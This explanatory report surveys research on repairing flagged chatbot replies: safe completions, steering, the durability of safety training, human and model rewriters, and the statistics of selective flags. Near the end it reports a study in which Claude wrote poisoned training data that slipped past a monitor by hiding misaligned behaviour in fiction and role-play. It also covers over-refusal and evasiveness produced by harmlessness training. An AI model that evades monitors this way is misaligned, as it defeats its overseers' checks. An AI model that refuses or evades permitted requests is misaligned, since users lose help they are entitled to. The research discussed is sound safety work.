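The true leak rates may be higher than the table suggests, because Claude rated harm on dual-use requests an average of 0.71 points lower than the students did on the four-level scale. That check used replies from only one model, so the gap could differ for other models.

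Rewording a request can still change whether a model answers it safely. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model five wordings of every dual-use request. On average, a model answered all five safely for 53% of the requests, all five unsafely for 21%, and gave a mixture for 25%. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model that Uppaal and colleagues describe as trained on safe completions, had the highest score for helpfulness within safe limits, at only 0.56 out of 1.

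When GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply, it could often correctly classify the request, if asked separately, as one that called for a restricted answer or a refusal. In those cases, the failure was in keeping to the limit while writing the reply. Training examples that show exactly where to stop may help more with such failures than examples that only label the request as risky.

Performance was much worse on prompts that combined text with images. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions among the models tested, but it averaged only 7.9%. The behaviour may not carry over from text to images.

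Neither benchmark compares the same model trained in both ways, so they don't show that plain refusals would have worked better. OpenAI's controlled experiment makes that comparison, and its severity data count against part of the objection. A refusal-trained model that misclassifies a dangerous request as harmless is likely to answer it in full, while a safe-completion model that makes the same error can still leave out the most dangerous details.

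That answer is weaker for subjects where a single detail, such as a missing step in making a weapon, could cause most of the harm. A developer could keep plain refusals for a short list of such subjects and use safe completions elsewhere.

For some subjects, a plain refusal can do harm. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes training a model to reply supportively to prompts about self-harm. A classifier picked out 167 direct requests and 357 adversarial ones, which disguised what they were asking for. For the direct requests, the researchers used a general language model's replies as training targets. For the adversarial ones, they gave a model the undisguised version and asked it for a safe completion. They report that this small set was enough for the model to learn the behaviour. Reviewers could use the same method on flagged jailbreaks by restating the request plainly before anyone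 writes the new reply.

### Refusing first, then offering an alternative

A reply can refuse clearly and still give the user an explanation and an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) produced such replies without any training. Its method adds two "directions" to a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it writes.

The researchers calculated the refusal direction as the average of the model's activations for harmful prompts it refused minus the average for harmful prompts it answered. To find the alternative direction, they compared refusals that gave a reason and an alternative with one-sentence refusals of the same requests, then removed the part it shared with the refusal direction. The method steers the model only if its activations for a request already point, on average, towards refusal.

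The strengths of the two directions change as the reply gets longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, at token $i$ of a maximum $T = 512$, they are

$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = 1.5\left(1-\sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = 1.0\left(1+\sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

At the start, the push towards refusal is 1.5 and the push towards an alternative is 1.0. By token 128, the push towards refusal has fallen to 0.75 and the push towards an alternative has risen to 1.5. The reply should therefore open with a refusal and then move on to a constructive alternative.

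Kwon and colleagues tested the method on four sets of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Measure | Llama-3.1, before | Llama-3.1, after | Qwen2.5, before | Qwen2.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with an alternative | 24.5% | 74.6% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Unsafe share of those replies | 8.6% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| Replies with a safe alternative | 22.4% | 61.1% | 84.3% | 83.1% |

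Llama gave nearly three times as many safe alternatives and was no more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. But the share of all replies that contained an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to 13%. Qwen already offered alternatives to most harmful requests and did not improve. When the researchers pushed Llama only towards alternatives, 24.9% of its alternatives were unsafe, so the initial push towards refusal did prevent some unsafe alternatives.

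Developers could use this method to draft replacement responses, but at Llama's leak rate a reviewer would have to reject almost one in five. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a reply in a second pass may give better results. The extra pass would delay replies in a live chat, but the delay matters much less when a developer is repairing old conversations.

The refusal doesn't have to come first in the training text. Kim and Kim moved the stock refusal sentence from the start of the training replies to the end. Llama-3.1-8B then answered more harmless requests, rising from about 40% on both tests to 60% on one and 54% on the other, and still answered no more than 4% of harmful requests. The training replies contained explanations rather than alternatives, so nobody knows yet whether replies that offer alternatives would leak more harmful content if the refusal came last.

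### How well the behaviour survives later training

Later training can erase much of what a model learned in safety training, as it did with the first baked-in chatbots. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the safe reply affects how much the model retains. The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. The replies to the harmful requests were either stock refusals or specific replies that explained the harm and redirected the user. They then trained each model on another 10,000 harmless examples.

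An LLM judge measured how often the models gave harmful replies to a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | Stock refusals: at first, then after more training | Specific replies: at first, then after more training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3%, 74.8% | 28.8%, 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9%, 86.5% | 10.5%, 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9%, 79.8% | 35.1%, 60.6% |

Specific replies gave better results at both stages in all three models. Over-refusal was about the same with either kind of reply in the one model tested for it. Even so, all three models ended up giving harmful replies to most of the requests. Better replacement responses reduced the damage from later training, but that training still needs safety examples.

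Zhang and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite because it has little connection to the request or to the way the model normally writes. Their models learned a fixed refusal in about 100 training steps, as fast as they learned an unrelated fixed sentence. On one small batch of harmful prompts, the stock refusal had a loss of 6.74, compared with 1.23 for specific replies, and its gradient was about eight times as large. The specific replies may also have been longer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of length and content.

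The researchers also built preference pairs for DPO. For each prompt, they sampled 50 replies and chose a safe one using the product of its helpfulness and safety scores, much as OpenAI does in its reward. The gains were smaller. In Vicuna-7B, 7.6% of replies were harmful with ordinary safety pairs and 3.5% with the new ones, but after further training these rates rose to 48.5% and 45.8%.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments only partly replicate OpenAI's result. Their specific replies mostly explain and redirect, whereas a safe completion may also answer part of the original question. The experiments support giving reasons and alternatives, but they don't show how much restricted information a reply can safely include.

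### Replying to a complaint about an unsafe turn

In an earlier experiment, *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) trained chatbots to respond well after they had said something unacceptable. The researchers started with conversation excerpts that ended in an unsafe message. One crowdworker wrote an objection to the message, and another wrote a polite reply that accepted the criticism. After checking, the researchers had 7,881 such conversations.

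Before this training, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters apologised in 19.2% of its replies to complaints, and it often defended itself or ignored the criticism. Afterwards it apologised about 90% of the time. When asked which replies would lead to a more civil conversation, human judges preferred the trained model's to the original's by 83% to 17%. They also preferred the trained model's replies, by a similar margin, to those of a chatbot that changed the subject whenever a classifier detected unsafe content.

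These examples teach a model to recover from a bad turn, like the example made by cutting Dana's conversation at the later of the two possible points. They suit flagged conversations in which the user has complained, but they can't prevent the first failure, and Ung and colleagues did not claim they would.

The researchers mixed the apologies with an equal weight of ordinary conversation to keep the chatbot from apologising all the time. In one version, only the ordinary conversations came with descriptions of the speakers' personalities, and the chatbot learned to treat a missing description as a cue to apologise. It then said "sorry" in 25% of its replies in ordinary conversation, and only 40% of those apologies were appropriate. Developers who mix repaired conversations with other data should therefore give both the same format, including any system instructions and character descriptions.

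## Who should write the replacement: people or models

After a reviewer decides what a new reply should do, a person or a model has to write it. Models can now draft a fluent reply to almost any flagged conversation in seconds, so the benefit of using a human writer is less obvious than it once was.

Developers can combine people and models in four main ways. The table shows the estimated human time each would take for 10,000 replies. The estimates use invented times of 15 minutes to write a reply, 6 to edit one, and 3 for a second person to check it. In the last two rows, people check only one reply in 20.

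| Author | Steps | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writing from scratch | Read the conversation and the policy, write the reply, have a second expert check it | 3,000 hours |
| Person editing a model's draft | Have a model write a draft, correct it, have a second person check it | 1,500 hours |
| Model following written rules | Have the model criticise and rewrite the old reply under the rules, check a sample | 25 hours |
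| Model using the user's complaint | Pick out complaints that would apply to any user, have the model rewrite the old reply with the complaint in view, check a sample | 25 hours |

The last two figures leave out the time it takes to write the rules. They also leave 9,500 replies that nobody has read.

### People writing from scratch

*SAFECONV* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the larger attempts to have people write replacements. The team collected 160,000 short conversations from Chinese social media and assigned three annotators to each. The annotators labelled the messages as safe or unsafe and found 26,847 unsafe replies. For unsafe messages, they marked the offending words and wrote an alternative that fitted the conversation and kept it going.

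The whole project took a month and cost 57,600 yuan, or 0.36 yuan per conversation. At that price, the seven annotators had to work fast, completing 480,000 readings at about nine seconds each if they worked 22 eight-hour days. Most conversations were safe and needed only a label, but the rewriting was probably hurried too. In one published example, someone mentions losing a wallet, and the annotator replaces the unsafe reply "You are really stupid" with "You are so careless!" as the safe alternative.

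The researchers tried five annotation companies and rejected four. One researcher then read 100 conversations from every batch of 10,000 and sent the batch back if more than 5% of those contained an error. Even so, the annotators agreed only moderately on which messages were unsafe (kappa 0.61), and they would probably have disagreed more on what the chatbot should have said instead.

Hiring more skilled people doesn't remove this problem, because they still fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked replies to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. The annotators weren't writing the replies, but a writer with the same assumption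 would have included the number. Correcting such a mistake often means collecting the data again, and even correct data goes out of date when the policy changes.

### Teaching a model to copy human rewrites

Zhang, Jin and colleagues used their annotators' replies to train a small model that takes a conversation and an unsafe reply and writes a safe one. They tested it on four Chinese chatbots. According to an automatic safety checker, rewriting removed 60% to 68% of the unsafe replies. After they trained the small model further with the checker's verdict as the reward, rewriting removed 80% to 86%.

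The checker's own scores could have been misleading because it had become the training target, but human annotators confirmed the improvement. They judged 92.6% of the original replies unsafe, compared with 36.5% after rewriting and 9.7% after the further training. The rewritten replies fitted their conversations about as well as the originals but contained slightly less information.

The rewriter did worse when it could see only the unsafe reply. For the largest chatbot, about 161 of 503 unsafe replies were still unsafe after rewriting when the rewriter saw the preceding message, compared with about 256 when it didn't. Whoever writes the replacement, person or model, needs to see the conversation as well as the unsafe reply.

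The model sometimes copied the unsafe reply unchanged, which the researchers blame on training pairs in which the old and new replies were nearly the same. At other times it removed only part of the problem. For example, it shortened "He is such a stupid person" to "He is such a person", which is still unkind.

The researchers argue that replies written for the conversation are better than canned ones because they are more varied and relevant, but they never trained a chatbot on each kind to compare the results. The experiments with BlenderBot and with stock refusal sentences are better evidence for that claim.

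### Physicians editing models' replies

Medicine provides the clearest comparison of expert and model authors. In 2025, OpenAI published *HealthBench*, a test made up of 5,000 health conversations. The 262 physicians who helped build it wrote criteria for what a good reply to each conversation should include or avoid. A language model scores replies against these criteria.

OpenAI also had physicians write replies themselves. Some worked without AI help, while others could see replies from OpenAI's models and try to improve on them. Of those who saw model replies, one group saw replies from models released in August and September 2024, and another saw replies from April 2025 models.

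Physicians who wrote without AI help scored lower than the 2024 models. Physicians who could see the 2024 models' replies wrote better ones than the models or the unaided physicians. About seven months later, physicians who were given the April 2025 replies no longer improved on them by this measure. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so a physician who edits every draft today probably adds even less to the average score.

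The scoring may exaggerate the models' advantage over physicians working alone. Thorough replies score higher against a list of criteria, and a busy doctor is likely to write a short reply that leaves out items a model would include. This matters less when comparing the two groups of editors, because both started from long drafts.

Physicians' edits can also be useful even when the average score doesn't improve. If physicians correct a dangerous error in one reply and delete a helpful detail from another, the score may not change, although the first edit matters far more. A developer could keep the useful corrections by sending physicians only the drafts that seem doubtful. *HealthBench* also didn't test how training on the edited replies affects a model.

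The physicians still decided what counted as a good reply, since they wrote the criteria. But experts don't always agree on what makes a reply good. The clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Models rewriting under written rules

Anthropic's early method for having a model correct itself is still the pattern for many later ones. As Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constitutional AI*, they began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests meant to provoke harmful replies. One user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app for it. The rest of the process had four steps:

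1. A fixed instruction asked the model to identify what was harmful in its reply. It wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
2. A second instruction asked it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new version advised against the idea.
3. The program repeated both steps on the new version, each time drawing one of 16 written principles at random.
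4. The researchers trained a fresh model on the original requests and the rewritten replies, leaving out the criticisms.

They applied this to 182,831 requests. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. With four revisions per request, the process produced about 731,000 rewritten replies. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 61,000 hours to write them.

The first revision nearly always removed most of the harm, and later ones reduced it less. A reward model trained on human judgements scored each successive revision higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. Developers who revise a reply too many times may therefore end up with one that is safe but unhelpful.

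The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewrites tended to be less harmful than the originals. For the largest models, skipping the criticism made almost no difference. Bai and colleagues kept it partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. But a model can write a sound rewrite after a faulty criticism, so a reviewer can't assume the criticism explains the change.

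Crowdworkers found the model trained on the rewrites alone less harmful than one trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful than one trained on people's judgements of harm, and less helpful than both. The method did better than human feedback only after a second training stage, which used reinforcement learning and had a model compare pairs of replies under the same kind of principles.

After too much of that second stage, the model added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most hostile requests. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

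Human judgements had caused a similar fault in Anthropic's earlier chatbot. Anthropic had told crowdworkers to choose the less harmful reply, and few replies are less harmful than "I can't answer that". The chatbot became evasive, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The instruction caused this, and a model given the same instruction might well have made the same choices.

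### GPT-4's search for its own fabrications

OpenAI used a similar loop to reduce GPT-4's false statements in tasks where the model has to stick to a text it has been given, such as summarizing. GPT-4 wrote a reply and then listed any made-up statements in it. If there were any, GPT-4 rewrote the reply without them and checked the new version in the same way. If it found none in the rewrite, the program saved the original and the rewrite as a preference pair for training the reward model. If it found more, the program tried again, up to five times.

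The same model wrote, corrected and approved each reply, so any fabrication it couldn't recognise stayed in. Suppose a summary of a company report contains a wrong date, which GPT-4 notices, and an invented quotation, which it doesn't. The rewrite corrects the date and keeps the quotation. If the two replies become a preference pair, the quotation does limited damage, because it is in both and the reward model learns from the difference between them. But a developer who used the rewrite as a supervised example would train the next model to reproduce the quotation.

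A fabrication that first appears in the rewrite is worse in a preference pair, because it becomes one of the differences between the "better" reply and the original, and the reward model may learn to favour it. Cutting doubtful sentences is also an easy way to pass the check, so the reward model might learn to prefer replies with less content.

OpenAI reports that its measures against fabrication raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. This gain isn't a measure of how well the loop worked, because it also reflects the user-flagged data and because TruthfulQA asks general questions without giving the model a text to stick to.

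### Breaking the rules into yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues found that models apply a long policy less reliably than they answer a short question. They therefore split OpenAI's rules for refusals into simple statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology, declines clearly, or criticises the user. A grading model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a formula combined these probabilities into a reward. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions.

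A model trained with this reward scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety rankings. The two were about equally safe, but the one trained on human rankings refused many more harmless requests. The experiment compared ways of scoring replies, not ways of writing them, but the same questions could serve as a checklist for rewrites and would make it clear which rule a rejected draft had broken.

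The grader has to be a capable model. On the hand-labelled set, the largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 43.8%, which is worse than guessing. If a reply has to pass six such questions and the errors are independent, even the largest grader gets all six right for only about 67% of replies.

### Turning complaints into corrected replies

A model writing a replacement can follow a rule about what kind of reply to write, but it can also use the user's complaint to learn what was wrong with the original. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) built a system at Meta based on this idea. They used conversations in which crowdworkers had objected to a chatbot's bad reply in their next message. In one example, the person says the chatbot has changed the subject too quickly and suggests going back to fruit drinks.

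The researchers used the labels on only a fifth of the training data, which gave them 7,768 labelled replies, including 1,376 that crowdworkers had corrected. They trained one model to tell good replies from bad and another, the corrector, to write a better reply from the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint.

The corrector then wrote 60 candidates for each bad reply. The first model picked the best candidate, or dropped the example if it rated all 60 as bad. The researchers also tried to keep only complaints that a model could act on, because one like "You are talking nonsense!" shows that a reply was bad but not how to improve it. They used the complaints that resembled the chatbot's next message in the original conversation, about 62% of the total.

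Finally, they trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot on the results. Crowdworkers talked to each version and marked its replies as good or bad. "Overlap" measures how closely the words in a version's replies matched those in human-written replies, in conversations on new topics.

| Training data | Replies marked good | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 33.2% | 15.3 |
| Human corrections only | 39.4% | 17.9 |
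| With model corrections and unlabelled replies judged good | 41.9% | 18.5 |
| The same, with bad replies penalised | 45.5% | 17.7 |

The model's corrections seem to have helped, but not by much. Without them, the overlap in the third row falls from 18.5 to 17.9, the same as with human corrections alone. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues trained the chatbot on a quarter as many human corrections, a few hundred replies, and its overlap was 18.9, as good as the whole system's. The crowdworkers' ratings favour the system more, but its lead over human corrections alone is only 2.5 points.

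Finding the bad replies was a bigger obstacle in practice. In the crowdworkers' conversations, the first model told good replies from bad with about 95% accuracy when it could read the user's next message and about 75% when it couldn't. In the public's conversations with BlenderBot 3, its accuracy was 60% with the next message and 57% without it; guessing would give 50%. Crowdworkers had to explain what was wrong, whereas the public often changed the subject or left.

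### How much a complaint tells a current model

In 2022, models that corrected responses needed training to use a complaint, but current models can use one without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, which used planted errors, gives the clearest measure of how much the complaint helps with the correction.

The researchers took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, together with answers from OpenAI's o3. A model then damaged each answer in four separate ways, by swapping a cause with its effect, removing an essential detail, replacing a name, or reversing a condition. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive users lost its condition and would have deleted every user. The same model wrote complaints of varying detail. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash (large) and Qwen3-8B (small), tried to repair the answers.

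| Information given to the model | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The large model found most of these errors by itself, so the full complaint helped with only about one answer in eleven. In the less reliable test on real conversations, the complaint helped more often, in 215 of 1,000 cases. This is plausible because people often object to something that no reader could infer from the conversation.

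A developer who lets a model choose between revisions made with and without the complaint may lose this benefit. When the large model repaired planted errors, the judge preferred the revision made without the complaint 37.8% of the time, preferred the one made with it 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. The judge tended to favor style, and revisions made without the complaint changed more of the style, while those made with it changed more of the content.

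The judge was also least accurate on the errors where it was most needed. When the large model judged the small model's repairs, it picked the correct one 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with a complaint, compared with 87.7% for errors it could fix unaided.

A model that sees the user's complaint when writing the new reply may start by apologising for a mistake that isn't in the repaired conversation, because the new reply replaces the old one and comes before the complaint. Faults like this might help explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi got worse results when they trained models on rewrites that took the complaint into account. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame biased judges for such results, but they didn't train any models on their own revisions, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

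### The case for human writers

People have to decide the cases that a policy leaves open. Whether a chatbot should help a user turn on her boyfriend's location sharing while he sleeps depends on how the company weighs his privacy against her worry, and the company is responsible for that choice. A model can then apply the decision to thousands of conversations. But if the model also makes the decision, the company has adopted a policy that nobody there chose, and it may not notice until users complain.

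People also know things that are missing from both the conversation and the model. NVIDIA's employees knew that "RESS" stood for Real Estate & Site Services, which the assistant could not have learned by criticising its own answer. People may also know that a helpline closed last month or what a new slang term means. This is a reason to use people with the relevant knowledge, not people in general, since the annotators who favoured the US hotline were also human.

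Another reason to involve human reviewers is that the biases they share are less likely to match the model's. When one model writes the bad reply, rewrites it and checks the result, a single blind spot can affect all three steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that do safety research. They share weights, training methods and data, so their errors are more strongly correlated than those of human researchers and may be harder to spot. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, although they learn from much of the same text.

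An editor who sees a polished draft first may accept its framing and correct only the wording. Editors are more likely to notice what the draft leaves out if they write a few lines about what the reply should do before reading it.

### The case for models

Model-written replacements are so cheap that a developer can discard most of them. Meta's engineers, for example, generated several replies to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. A developer can also have a model rewrite every replacement when the policy changes, which would be too expensive with human writers. In *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets* (2024), Ajayi, Negi and colleagues revised unsafe replies automatically, citing the cost and slowness of crowdsourcing.

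Models are also more consistent than people. If three of ten annotators misinterpret an ambiguous rule, about 30% of the replies will contradict the rest, and the next model will learn inconsistent behavior. A single model is more likely to interpret the rule the same way throughout. If it misinterprets the rule, nearly all the replies will be wrong, but the error will be much easier to find than scattered human errors. A reviewer will see the pattern after reading a few replies and can correct the rule and run the model again.

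Another advantage of model-written replies is that they are close to what the next version would write anyway. Suppose a 100-token reply from an earlier version has a typical per-token probability of 0.7, or an average loss of 0.36 per token. A person's reply of the same length might have a typical probability of 0.3, or a loss of 1.2 per token. The total loss is then 36 for the model's reply and 120 for the person's. Much of the difference comes from vocabulary and rhythm unrelated to the fault, and training on them changes the model in unintended ways. In one earlier experiment, stock refusals were far less probable under the models than specific replies were. They also had a much larger effect on the weights and wore off more easily.

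This benefit shrinks if a different model writes the replies. If a rewrite is too close to the bad reply, though, the next model learns little from it, or learns to make cosmetic changes.

Models may even be better at designing the repair as a whole. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents working as researchers had found training methods that reduced common failures, such as deception and sycophancy, more than experienced researchers' ideas did. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents could tell whether an idea had worked because there was a benchmark for these failures. A contested case like Dana's has no such benchmark until people decide what the right reply is.

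### Harmful training data that looks harmless

Checking replies one by one, whether by hand or with a classifier, can't guarantee that they are safe to train on. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic had Claude try to corrupt a small research model by writing training data that would cause misaligned behaviour and still get past a monitor resembling the company's own. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Passing a monitor is therefore weak evidence that rewritten replies are harmless. The experiment doesn't show that routine rewrites are harmful, because a model asked for ordinary safe completions isn't trying to corrupt the model trained on them.

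Data can also get past a screen when nobody has optimised it to do so. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes training models on two versions of the same false facts. Only one version made the models misaligned. Neither Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, nor a GPT-4o judge could tell the versions apart.

Llama Guard also flagged 48.8% of a set of prudent financial advice and 18.3% of a set of good medical advice, although the GPT-4o judge rated all of it harmless. A developer who used Llama Guard as the final check on corrected answers would discard almost half of the sound financial answers and still accept the harmful set.

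A simple program that counted words did better when it had seen examples about every fact, separating the two versions with 89.3% accuracy. When the researchers trained it on six facts and tested it on a seventh, its accuracy fell to 59.6%, not far above chance. A filter built from known bad examples may therefore fail when the subject changes.

Human-written replies can have hidden effects too, but the risk is greater with models, mainly because one model can produce a whole training set with the same subtle fault. Whoever wrote the replies, developers can look for these effects by training a small model on the replies and testing its behaviour, including on subjects they don't mention.

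### Dividing the work

On this evidence, people should write the rules and decide the disputed cases, and models should write most of the replies. In Dana's case, a policy team would decide once whether the chatbot may explain open location sharing to someone who has just asked to hide it. A subject expert would then write a few replies that show where the chatbot should stop, and a model would use them to repair the hundreds of similar conversations.

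When a reply depends on a fact the model lacks, an expert can supply the fact and leave the wording to the model. When a user's complaint would apply to anyone, the model should be given the complaint for its revision. If the judge prefers a revision made without the complaint to one made with it, a person should choose between them, because the judge is least reliable in those cases.

A second model, preferably from another developer, can check every reply against short yes-or-no questions. People should read the replies it rejects and a random sample of those it passes. They should also compare edited and unedited drafts without knowing which is which. They should do this separately for each subject and repeat it with each new model. If edits no longer improve replies about recipes but still improve those about medication, the editors can move to medication.

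For the 10,000 replies in the first table, the work might be divided like this:

| Replies | Author | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 examples that show how to apply the rules | Experts, from scratch | 90 hours |
| 500 disputed cases | Experts, from scratch | 150 hours |
| 1,000 that depend on missing facts or a user's complaint | People, editing drafts | 150 hours |
| 8,200 others | Models, with one in 20 checked | about 20 hours |

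The total is about 410 hours instead of 3,000, not counting time spent on rejected drafts. The last row is the weak point. If people check 410 of those 8,200 replies and find no serious faults, as many as 0.7% could still have one, which would leave about 60 bad replies in the training set. The developer can reduce that number by checking more replies on the subjects where a fault would do the most harm.

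## Why training only on flagged failures misleads: the statistics

Some kinds of failure are far more likely to be flagged than others, and well-written replacement responses can't make up for that. If a developer trains on flagged conversations and then counts flags to see whether the training worked, they can see a large improvement while most of the harder-to-detect failures remain. Statisticians have studied the same problem in wages, bail decisions and policing, and several of their remedies carry over to chatbots.

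### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether that person will fail to return to court. Court records show this only for the defendants whom judges released. Nobody knows what the others would have done, and the released defendants aren't a random sample. A program trained on these records may make wrong predictions about the kinds of people judges usually detain.

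A child maltreatment hotline is a closer match to flagged conversations. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studied calls to one in Allegheny County. Call workers choose which reports to investigate, and the researchers could see only for those reports whether the child was later placed in care outside the home.

For a chatbot, let $Y = 1$ if a conversation contains a failure, and let $S = 1$ if a flag leads a reviewer to check it. $X$ stands for what the developer can measure about every conversation, such as its subject and length. The developer wants $P(Y \mid X)$, the failure rate among all conversations of a given kind, but triage gives only $P(Y \mid X, S=1)$, the rate among flagged ones. The two are related by

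$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid X, S{=}1)\,P(S{=}1 \mid X) + P(Y \mid X, S{=}0)\,P(S{=}0 \mid X)$$

The developer can calculate everything on the right except $P(Y \mid X, S{=}0)$, the failure rate among conversations that nobody flagged.

The flagged rate equals the overall rate if, among conversations with the same $X$, failures and good replies are equally likely to be flagged. Random selection would meet this condition, but a useful classifier doesn't, because it flags failures more often than good replies.

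Measuring more about each conversation doesn't solve the problem. If $X$ includes the whole text, a classifier with a fixed threshold either always or never flags a given text, so the developer has no labels for the texts the classifier never flags. Users' flags also depend on things outside the text. Someone who followed the chatbot's advice and saw it fail is more likely to flag the conversation than someone who never tried the advice.

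Economists had met a version of this problem decades earlier. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, considered wages, which researchers can observe only for people who work. In simplified form, the average wage among workers is

$$E(W \mid X, \text{working}) = X\beta + E(U \mid \text{working})$$

where $X\beta$ is the part of the wage that measured characteristics predict and $U$ is the effect of everything unmeasured. In a random sample the last term would be zero. Among workers it usually isn't, and it can vary with anything that affects who works. Having children affects whether a woman takes a job, so it may appear to lower her wage even if it has no such effect. Similarly, if people press thumbs-down more readily in a phone app than on a website, the app's replies will look worse even if they are equally good.

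Heckman corrected for this by estimating the missing term under the assumption that the unmeasured influences follow a normal distribution. That assumption would be hard to defend for chatbot failures. But unflagged conversations usually still exist, and a reviewer can read them if the privacy terms allow. Courts don't have this option, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

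### Two kinds of failure

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations containing 2,000 failures. Half the failures are blunt, as when a man asks for his former wife's new address and the chatbot helps him find it. The other half are gradual, building up over several messages as Dana's conversation did. The flags catch 80% of the blunt failures but only 5% of the gradual ones.

Blunt failures therefore make up 94% of the flagged failures, although they are only half of all failures. The developer repairs the flagged conversations and trains on them. Because nearly all the examples are blunt, training removes 90% of blunt failures and 10% of gradual ones. In the next million conversations, the counts are:

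| | Blunt | Gradual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures before training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged before training | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Failures after training | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged after training | 80 | 45 | 125 |

Flagged failures fall by 85%, from 850 to 125, but true failures fall by only 50%, from 2,000 to 1,000. Recall therefore drops from 42.5% to 12.5%, even though the classifier and its threshold have not changed. A developer who measured recall before training and assumed it still held would estimate that 294 failures remained (125/0.425), rather than the true 1,000.

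The gap has a simple form. Let $n_k$ be the number of failures of type $k$, $r_k$ the share of them that flags catch, and $d_k$ the share that training removes. Then

$$\text{fall in flagged failures} = \frac{\sum_k n_k r_k d_k}{\sum_k n_k r_k}, \qquad \text{fall in all failures} = \frac{\sum_k n_k d_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

The two are equal if flags catch every type of failure equally often, if training removes the same share of every type, or if catch rates and improvements are unrelated across types. Training on flagged conversations tends to make them related, because most of the examples come from the types that flags catch best. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in courts and hospitals, where the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

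### What happens over several rounds

If the developer repeats the process and each round has the same effect, the results are:

| Round | Blunt failures | Gradual failures | Flagged failures | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 | 42.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 125 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10 | 810 | 49 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 729 | 37 | 5.1% |

After three rounds, flagged failures have fallen by 96% and true failures by 64%. By then nearly all the flagged failures are gradual, which an attentive reviewer would notice. But the developer never gets more than 50 gradual examples in a round, which is little to train on.

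Retraining the classifier on its own confirmed flags could make this worse, because most of those flags are for blunt failures. If retraining halved the catch rate for gradual failures in both the second and third rounds, only about 10 of the 730 remaining failures would be flagged, a recall of 1.4%.

Where reviewers spend their time can create another feedback loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends police to areas where they have recorded crimes before. In its model, each ball in an urn stands for a recorded crime, and the ball's colour shows which of two areas the crime was in. Every day the program draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends an officer to that area. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

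Suppose a visit to area A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to area B 11% of the time. Ensign and colleagues proved that the program will eventually send almost every patrol to B. This happens even if the officers' records are accurate, because the program keeps adding to the count for the area where it already sends the most patrols. If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on the starting counts.

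Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because residents can report crime regardless of where the police are, but they don't remove it. If police visits find crime 5% of the time in one area and 20% in the other, and the program weights reports and discoveries equally, then by Ensign and colleagues' formula the quieter area ends up with 13% of the patrols although it has 20% of the crime.

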